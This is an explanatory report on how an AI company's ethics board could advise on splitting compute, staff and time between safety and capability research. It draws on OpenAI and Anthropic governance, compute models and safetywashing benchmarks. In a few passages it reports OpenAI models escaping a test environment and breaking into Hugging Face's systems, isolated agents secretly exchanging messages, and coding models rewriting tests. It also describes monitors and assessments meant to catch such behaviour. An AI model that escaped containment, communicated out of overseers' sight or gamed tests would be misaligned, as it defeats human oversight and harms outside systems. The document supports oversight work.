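# Advising an AI Company's Leadership on How to Balance Safety Research Against Speed

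## Ethics boards, research agendas and the choice between safety and speed

Companies that build advanced AI models divide their research between making the models more capable and making them less likely to cause harm. The companies' leaders decide how much computing power, staff and time each gets, and outsiders see little of how they decide. An ethics board could advise them on the split. Universities and hospitals have long used such boards to review studies on human subjects, and several technology companies have set up their own. The idea that an AI company's ethics board should also comment on what the company researches is newer, and its proponents have only outlined it.

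Spending on compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models, shows how large the resources are. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### What an ethics board is

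*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Most ethics boards can only advise. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advises the company's leadership, whereas Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Some boards consist of employees, and others sit outside the company under a contract.

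An ethics board usually gives advice, whereas a board of directors legally governs the company, sets its strategic priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Some AI companies also have a body above the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, also describes such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

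An internal safety team runs experiments, tests models and builds safeguards, and it depends on the company's managers for its budget. An ethics board doesn't run experiments, so it can argue for a larger safety budget without asking for anything for itself.

An auditor or outside evaluator checks facts. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Whether Anthropic ought to move that fast, or put more of its compute into safety, is a question for an adviser. As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and an ethics board should probably expect the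 same condition. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A regulator's decisions are backed by law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Regulators could extend the wait, as the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ reported in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). If an ethics board recommended the same wait, the lab could decline. Companies in the United States have considerable freedom to do so because, as Chan and Huamani note, the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

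### Six responsibilities, and where research priorities fit

Schuett and colleagues propose six things that an ethics board at an AI company could do:

- advise the board of directors on strategy;
- oversee the release of models and the publication of research, for instance by making it the norm that outsiders use a powerful model through a controlled interface and cannot download it;
- support risk assessments, by pointing out hazards that the company has missed, trying to get past a safety filter or commissioning an outside test;
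- review how the company manages risk in general, including whether it follows its own policies;
- interpret the company's ethics principles, either in the abstract or in a concrete case such as a new research project;
- serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

One ethics board could take on several of these responsibilities, and the list is not exhaustive. Its advice to directors could cover research priorities, as well as commercial strategy, partnerships, fundraising and mergers. Schuett and colleagues argue that directors need an independent ally in the company because many of them work part-time and rely on information from the managers they oversee.

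The three suggest that an ethics board could argue for more work on safety and alignment, and could caution the company against advancing capabilities faster than safety measures. They call the principle behind this differential technological development, which means advancing protective technology ahead of the dangerous technology it guards against. They spend a few sentences on this and don't say how much more safety research a board should ask for, or how anyone would measure the amount a company already does.

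They say the advice is more likely to work if the ethics board can speak directly to the directors, ideally to a committee that deals with risk, and if the directors understand the risks and want to act on them. Directors who care mostly about profit or prestige can ignore the advice, because an ethics board can seldom force them to do anything.

Other items on the list also touch on research. For example, an ethics board that interprets principles might find that a project violates one of them. But a lab could pass every such review and still spend nearly all its resources on capability. Only the advisory role covers how the lab divides its resources between safety and capability.

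### What a research agenda consists of

A research agenda is the lines of research a lab pursues and the compute, staff and time it gives to each. Companies describe their agendas to the public in broad terms, but Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has described in unusual detail the long series of allocation decisions that make up an agenda inside the lab.

Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months and rank them, Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). The research staff, then about 500 people, learn the priorities partly from what the two leaders tell them and partly from which projects get compute. Chen said that telling a team OpenAI cannot fund its project right now is one of the hardest parts of the job, and that people try to make "backroom deals" for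 chips. Chen also said that exploratory research takes more compute than training the finished models. An ethics board that reviewed only the large training runs would therefore miss the bigger part of the research.

Half a year later, Chen gave more detail in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). The high-level roadmap stays stable, while the order of the work and the resources behind each part change. Each research unit ties three to five large bets to the roadmap and gets large blocks of compute for them, plus a pool that its managers can allocate as they see fit.

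Besides allocating compute, leaders shape a research agenda by hiring the people who will use it, deciding the order of large training runs, and starting and dropping whole lines of work. A lab that starts its next big model early has less time to study the current one. OpenAI's work on reasoning, which trains language models to think through a problem before they answer, began when the lab already had a method that worked, and colleagues asked why anyone should try another. Chen told Latent Space that it took conviction from Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and a lot of steering to get the company behind it. Some other lines of work began with a single researcher who had good evidence.

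So research executives set the agenda from month to month, and they rank some way below the directors to whom Schuett and colleagues would address the advice. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team's work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported from several sources that the team never got anything close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and teams could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said that executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune's questions. If the sources are right, the leadership's public promise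 did not determine what was decided at the quarterly meetings, and an ethics board would need to know who attends them.

Who has the last word can change quickly, and Chen's account from 2025 may already be out of date. Senior leaders have since left OpenAI in rapid succession, and The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes power gathering around Greg Brockman, the company's president.

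### Safety, alignment and capability research

Capability research, such as OpenAI's work on reasoning, aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems. For example, a team might build a classifier, a second model that reads users' requests and blocks requests for help with a biological weapon.

Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, researchers might test whether a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests will quietly rewrite the tests instead, and then look for a change in training that prevents this.

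The line between safety and capability is blurred in places. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it less likely to give harmful ones and also make it a better product. In the Latent Space interview, Chen grouped alignment with post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, as a single area of OpenAI's research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule for such cases, under which compute counts as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition. They worry that a company under pressure to slow down will misclassify its work, which comes close to what critics call safetywashing, or presenting capability progress as safety progress. A drawback of the strict rule is that it classifies a good deal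 of useful alignment work as capability work.

The safety share is the fraction of a lab's research resources that goes to safety research. A figure for it means little unless readers know which resource was measured and what total it was divided by. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the compute that serves customers. The economist Li Gan includes it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which imagines a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Measured against research compute alone, that lab's safety share is 5 out of 55, or about 9 percent.

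Anthropic published its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI systems do themselves and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) explained in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs.

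### How safety and speed compete

Gan's model divides all compute among safety research, capability research and customers, so any increase for safety research has to come from the other two. Real labs have little spare compute to ease this tradeoff. Anthropic's share-offering documents, which Gan quotes, describe its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and state that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

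Taking compute from capability research slows it by less than one might expect, though. Gan illustrates the model by assuming that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Suppose the imagined lab doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent by cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent. The pace of capability research drops to √(45/50), or about 95 percent of what it was. If pace rose in proportion to compute, the loss would be 10 percent instead of about 5. Delays also compound in the model, because better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

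Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of no use without researchers to supply ideas worth running. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research followed the same rule, a lab that doubled its safety compute and hired nobody would get only about 37 percent more output. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula describes software progress in general, but it gives an ethics board a reason to ask about staff whenever a company offers chips. Staff are scarce, and Chen told Core Memory that Meta had tried to hire half of Chen's direct reports. Many researchers who could lead a safety project could also lead a capability project, so a lab that wants both has to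 choose where to put them.

The calendar is a third constraint. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, InfoQ reported. The company is also trying a short version of the wait that Amodei wants regulators to impose. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Such a rule is a gate, a condition that a company must meet before specified work may start or continue. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who said that the race between labs and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against that view, but six weeks is a modest test.

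A lab can do more safety research without slowing capability research by taking the additional compute from its customers. In Gan's model, capability research then keeps its share of compute, and every new capability arrives on the same date as it would have otherwise. Gan works through a plan that gives safety relatively more compute early on, in a scenario where the lab would otherwise reach the most advanced models in 18 months. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent at full speed, the plan lowers it to 51 percent. Gan builds the scenario on judgments about risk and does not offer these numbers as forecasts, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size. The lab would also give up revenue, and it would still have to find the researchers.

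## Setting up the board's mandate and its line to the decision-makers

An ethics board that wants a lab to give safety research more compute has to reach the people who allocate compute before they decide. Whether it can depends mostly on the terms the company and the board agree on at the start. Schuett and colleagues discuss those terms for ethics boards in general. Some of their answers change when the board advises on a research agenda, because a lab sets its agenda differently from how it decides on a release.

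### Why agenda advice needs its own timetable

When a company releases a model, it has a finished product, a file of test results and an executive who must approve the launch by a set date. So an ethics board that reviews releases knows what to read, whom to write to and how long it has, and a successful objection delays the launch.

A research agenda has no launch date. OpenAI re-ranks its projects every month or two and has set compute budgets each quarter. A safety team can lose a little priority or compute each time without anyone deciding to neglect safety. A review at release comes too late to help because the lab has already spent the compute.

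Few ethics boards have met often enough to follow a planning cycle like OpenAI's. The board of Axon, a police-equipment maker, had two official meetings a year, and Google's short-lived advisory council planned four. If a board met every six months, OpenAI's leaders would re-rank their projects three to six times and set two compute budgets between meetings.

The ethics board needs a fixed place in the compute and budget cycle so that it sees each quarter's draft while leaders can still change it. It also needs a session before each large training run. Such a run is the closest thing in a research agenda to a release, because it commits a lot of compute on a known date and somebody has to approve it. Research leaders may fear that a quarterly review will slow them down. That fear would be reasonable if the board commented on all 300 projects, but much less so if it reviewed only the totals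 for safety and capability and the few largest projects.

### Inside or outside the company

The members of an internal ethics board know the company's habits and hear its gossip, so they will probably learn of a new line of research before it shows up in a budget. But executives can disband an internal board at any time, and a member who wants to cut the capability budget may be arguing against their own boss. Schuett and colleagues think people in that position find it much harder to talk openly about risks, especially when reducing them conflicts with profit. When an internal board goes wrong, it keeps agreeing with what the leaders had already planned.

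Members of an external board are freer to put the public's interest first, their contract can oblige the company to do certain things, and one board could serve several companies. Serving several would help a board advise on research agendas, since a board that saw three labs' budgets could tell each lab whether it spent an unusually low share on safety. But labs guard their research plans and would be especially reluctant to show them to a rival's adviser. External boards also take longer to learn how a company works, and if they don't learn it well, they end up commenting on published papers and last year's plans.

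A company that pays its ethics board directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta funds its Oversight Board indirectly, through a trust that it funded several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the members. The Oversight Board has a budget of $20 million a year. A board that advises on research would probably need far less, but it should have the money before it gives any unwelcome advice.

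For research priorities, an external board with a few liaisons, members who sit in on the company's own meetings, is probably best. Schuett and colleagues suggest sending liaisons to research projects and to the board of directors. Liaisons would learn most at the meeting where the company's leaders divide the compute.

### Choosing and removing members

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) failed before it had given any advice. Google announced the council in 2019 with eight members, who were going to publish a report on their discussions. Employees, including a group called Googlers Against Transphobia, petitioned the company to remove two controversial appointees. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

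Schuett and colleagues conclude that whoever picks the first members needs time and expertise, and that a special formation committee will often do the job better than the directors. Meta used one. ATEAC's failure also suggests that members of a board advising on research need the researchers' trust. An outside board learns much of what it knows from employees, and researchers who don't trust its members won't tell it much. A formation committee would do well to consult both safety and capability research staff before it names anyone.

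If the company also picks later members, it can change the board's direction over a few years without open conflict. A board that picks its own successors avoids this, but its members may all come to think alike. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member's removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never over the substance of a decision. Short terms can undo that protection. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A company that reappointed its advisers every year would never need to remove a critic, because it could let the term expire within months. It is a sign of trouble if the members who leave are the ones who pressed the company hardest.

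### Expertise, hours and votes

Schuett and colleagues think most ethics boards will need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that advises on a research agenda also needs somebody who has run a large research budget and can tell from a list of projects which ones are safety work in name only. Such people are scarce, and many have ties to a lab. Seniority helps on a board that can only advise, because executives are more likely to take senior people seriously, but fame mostly helps the company's publicity.

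A member who gives the board one or two hours a week has 13 to 26 hours a quarter, or about three to five minutes for each of 300 projects. At 15 to 20 hours a week, each project gets 39 to 52 minutes. Full-time members could spend longer, but few qualified people are free to serve full-time, so a small paid staff is more realistic. One sign that a board has too little time is that it accepts management's figures without asking how they were calculated.

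A strict voting rule can prevent a board from making any recommendations. If an ethics board has eleven members and a recommendation needs two thirds of all of them, it needs eight votes. When three members are away, the other eight must be unanimous. If the rule is instead a majority of those present, with a quorum of six, as few as four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds can bias a board toward inaction, and on a research agenda inaction means that the lab's existing plan goes ahead. Since the board's advice isn't binding, a low threshold does little harm, provided that the board reports the vote and any dissent with each recommendation. The board must also be able to call its own meetings. If only the company can call them, members may not learn that a training run has been brought forward until it has begun.

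### Whether to bind the company, and who has to answer

A company and an external board can agree by contract that the board's decisions are binding. Schuett and colleagues think such a board would achieve more, but expect many companies would refuse to create one. Even then, a company that ignores a binding decision faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding powers.

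Binding orders are poorly suited to research allocation. Restoring a deleted post has little effect on Meta, while moving a tenth of a lab's compute affects the whole company, and the ethics board knows less about the 300 projects than the people who rank them. It makes more sense to require the company to show the board the draft budget, hear its advice and answer in writing. Schuett and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the directors may override the ethics board only by the same majority that the ethics board reached. If the ethics board had voted nine to two, the directors would need a comparable majority to reject its advice and would have to put their vote on record.

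The company may interpret the remit of a board with binding powers so narrowly that no important decision falls under it. It may also leave an advisory board's recommendations unanswered if nobody is required to reply.

The ethics board should send its advice to the head of research, who should be required to reply, and copy the directors' risk committee. Both the ethics board and the committee should be able to read the reply. Research executives can act on the advice at once, but it criticizes their plans, so they may not pass it on if only they receive it. Directors can overrule the executives, but advice sent only to the directors may arrive after their quarterly meeting.

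### What OpenAI's bodies can require

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

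The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so this rule applies to capability research. In August 2026 the company paused some training and testing as a model approached that level in cybersecurity. A halt slows capability work but doesn't reassign the idle compute to safety researchers.

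One passage in the framework comes close to addressing the research agenda. OpenAI expects to need "significant progress" on large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time its models help each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. An ethics board could hold the company's leaders to this expectation, but nobody could prove that OpenAI had fallen short, because the passage gives no amount and the only safeguard listed for that threshold is a set of security controls.

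The committee got firmer powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees "safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. OpenAI also promised a contract that would give the committee an effective right to approve those processes and practices. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review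 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

Neither document covers how the company divides its research. A lawyer might argue that giving safety research too little compute is a "practice" in the development of models. Whether that argument would succeed depends on how OpenAI defines safety and security in its contract with the foundation. OpenAI had not published that definition by September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

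The publicly known uses of the committee's power all concern releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on other occasions. He reported no pushback. His testimony is decent evidence that the power over releases works, although *Not For Private Gain* points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee used it.

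The California agreement also requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's directors decide. This requirement serves the foundation's own work, so the committee could hardly use it to redirect the company's researchers. On a generous reading, it might support safety research that the foundation ran itself.

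An ethics board at OpenAI would have well-informed readers on the committee. Kolter is not a director of the company, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything the directors regularly get. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and should be able to read a research budget critically. But the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

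The committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model, but no published rule obliges anyone to respond if it tells the company to move compute from capability to safety research. The chief executive, who has the final say on releases under the framework, might respond anyway because the committee can stop the next launch.

### What Anthropic's trust can require

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports, but it doesn't run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust otherwise has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

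In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They would deal with long-range issues, such as making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks and not just to be first to market. The split between safety and capability work could be either kind of issue, because one quarter's budget is a day-to-day matter but a safety share that stays low for years is a long-range one.

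The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain decisions by the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes these as actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. That presumably includes a merger but not a routine compute budget.

The trust also has an advisory role. When a new trustee joined, Anthropic described the trust as advising the directors and leadership on how to get the most benefit from AI and mitigate its risks. That description easily covers research priorities. This role is the closest the trust comes to being an ethics board, and its advice should carry some weight because the trustees can replace most of the directors.

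It is less clear who would have to act on the advice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring even the release of a dangerous model to go to the directors. Trustees who wanted a larger share of the budget for safety would have to persuade the directors, who would then have to persuade Amodei, who is also a director. The trustees could threaten to replace directors, but that is a drastic way to change a budget, and drastic moves can fail. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 but had to take him back four days later.

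A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

### Google DeepMind's review committee

Schuett and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee as it stood in 2023. The committee oversaw the lab's human rights policy and had played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein structures. Its members seemed to be employees who served alongside their main jobs.

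That description does not cover research budgets. Employees on such a committee could still tell the lab's managers that safety research needed more compute, and they would know the projects well enough to say where. But those same managers would reply, and they could treat the request as a suggestion from colleagues.

### What the board may see

An ethics board needs to know how the company currently balances safety research against speed before it can advise on that balance. Management may leave out information, send it late or bury it in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assessors.

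Even a body with strong rights can miss a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. An ethics board should therefore have its own right to receive incident reports, because it can't ask about an incident it has never heard of.

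OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a new source of information. Staff from four outside organizations will work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
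- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior.
- Goodfire will study what goes on inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI covers compute and equipment but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee gets the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. An ethics board should ask for the unredacted findings too.

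Employees are harder to hear from. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce considers its own access well short of that. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

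The assessors can help an ethics board judge whether safety methods are keeping up with the models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss many cases of deception, for instance, the board would have a reason to ask for more researchers on those tests. But none of the four assignments covers how OpenAI divides its research compute. To learn that, the board would need the lab's compute records or an assessor assigned to that question.

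A pilot of six weeks or four months may also miss the relevant decision on the compute budget. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, an ethics board could read each report before the next compute budget is set.

### A model mandate clause

The firm powers at OpenAI concern releases, safety procedures and a halt to dangerous development, and those of Anthropic's trust concern who sits on the board of directors. An ethics board that wants a say in how a lab divides its research compute therefore needs a clause written for that purpose. The periods below are only suggestions, and each company would have to fill in the threshold for a large training run. The clause could read:

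1. The Ethics Board advises the Company on how to divide research compute, staff and time between safety research and capability research.
2. The Head of Research will send the Ethics Board each draft quarterly compute budget at least 15 working days before management adopts it, with the current division of resources and the records behind it. The same applies, at least 30 days ahead, to any training run that will use more than [X] percent of the quarter's research compute.
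3. The Ethics Board may interview research staff, and it will receive incident reports and the unredacted findings of outside assessors. Members will keep confidential information confidential.
4. The Ethics Board may convene itself at two days' notice. More than half of its members form a quorum, and a majority of those present may adopt advice.
5. The Ethics Board will send its advice to the Head of Research and to the directors' risk committee. Before management adopts the budget or starts the run, the Head of Research will accept or decline each recommendation in writing, with reasons, and send the reply to both bodies.
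6. The Company will not remove a member, decline to renew a member's term or reduce the Ethics Board's funding because of advice that the Ethics Board has given.

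## Working out how much of the research is safety work

An ethics board with a right to see the draft compute budget will receive a long list of projects, few of which have names that make clear whether the work is for safety. The board therefore has to sort the projects before it can add anything up. It should agree on the sorting rules with the head of research before anyone works out a total, because people who know which rule gives the better number will argue for that rule.

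### Three questions about each project

The board can ask the same questions about every large project:

- Would the lab do this work anyway, for the sake of its products?
- Does the work make the lab's models more capable in general?
- Which named risk does it reduce?

A project isn't safety research, whoever runs it, unless someone can name a specific risk that it reduces. "An agent copies customer data out of the company" is specific enough, but "irresponsible AI" is too vague. If the project reduces a named risk and the answer to both of the other questions is no, it is safety research. If it reduces a named risk but the answer to either of those questions is yes, it goes on a separate list of shared work.

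Dean and Larsen proposed a strict rule that would count everything on the shared list as capability work. That may suit a lab under orders to slow down, but an adviser who wants to know what the lab is doing should keep the list separate.

The product question draws partly on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The paper covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considers how reputation, regulation and the prospect of a more useful product might push a company to do each kind of research. Three kinds had few or no papers and weak incentives: deliberately building small deceptive models to study them, studying the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe from the start. A lab short of chips would probably cut such work early,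 so an ethics board has good reason to find out how much of it the lab is doing.

A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions protects people just as well if it also helps sales, so the board shouldn't treat profitable safety work as worthless. But the lab needs no advice to do work it would do anyway. The product question shows how much the leaders are giving up for safety, not how much safety they are getting.

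A safety team needs evidence of how much its work improves capabilities, because almost any discovery about how models work could help somebody build a better one. The simplest way to get it is to run a broad set of capability tests on a single model before and after applying the team's technique, and report both scores next to the safety result. A small capability gain needn't disqualify a project, but if the technique mostly raises capability scores, the team shouldn't count its computing as part of the safety budget.

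### Four hard cases

**Human feedback.** Researchers first developed training on people's ratings as a safety technique, Delaney and colleagues note, though it also improves the product. It was one of three pillars of OpenAI's alignment work before the summer of 2023, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). By then the company was warning that the technique would not scale to systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably supervise them. Any lab selling a chatbot would do this training anyway, so it belongs on the shared list.

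Some research on human feedback can more plausibly be counted as safety research. In an approach called debate, two AI systems criticize each other's reasoning and a person decides which is right, so that people can judge answers they couldn't check alone. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too early in its development to help with products. How a board classifies human feedback research affects the count a good deal, because 31 of their 80 papers were about it. Moving all 31 to the shared list would leave only 49.

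**Interpretability** research, which accounted for 19 of the 80 papers, tries to translate what happens inside a model into concepts people can understand. It counts as safety research for now because a lab can sell a model without understanding it, and because the research addresses a specific risk, that a model might pursue a goal its answers don't reveal. If engineers start using interpretability routinely to find out why a model fails at customers' tasks, the board should reconsider whether it still counts as safety research.

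**Monitoring** counts as safety work on all three questions, but much of it isn't research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Designing the detectors and testing whether a model can evade them are research. Running the detectors is an operating cost, which the accounts should list separately from the research.

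Some alignment work happens inside a product's training run. OpenAI, for instance, now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of its largest reinforcement learning runs, including by training models to be more honest about what they have done. A lab that does this should count only the extra compute it takes as safety research. Otherwise, the lab could count a huge capability run as safety research because a few percent of the training tasks were about honesty.

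**Automated researchers** are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The lab's chips can also be used for both safety and general research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to align very capable systems by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The project it announced then as safety research now looks a lot like the center of its general research program.

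Building AI agents that do research makes models better at research of every kind, so the board should count that work as capability research. Once the agents are running, the board can count their compute by project. If a fifth of it goes to alignment experiments, that fifth is safety research. OpenAI could probably supply the figure, because it already sorts its coding agents' output by activity, such as writing code or monitoring runs, and could sort it by purpose too. The board shouldn't give the lab credit for alignment research that the agents may do later. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

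### Safetywashing and the benchmark evidence

Labs often support claims about safety with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. Among the chat models, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation on the 12 tests.

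Next they ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that the more capable models tended to be less safe.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
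|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
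| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability and training compute. A lab could have raised its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues compare these correlations with the average correlation between two ability tests, 67.5 percent. The comparison slightly favors their case, because a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and will usually correlate more strongly with other measures.

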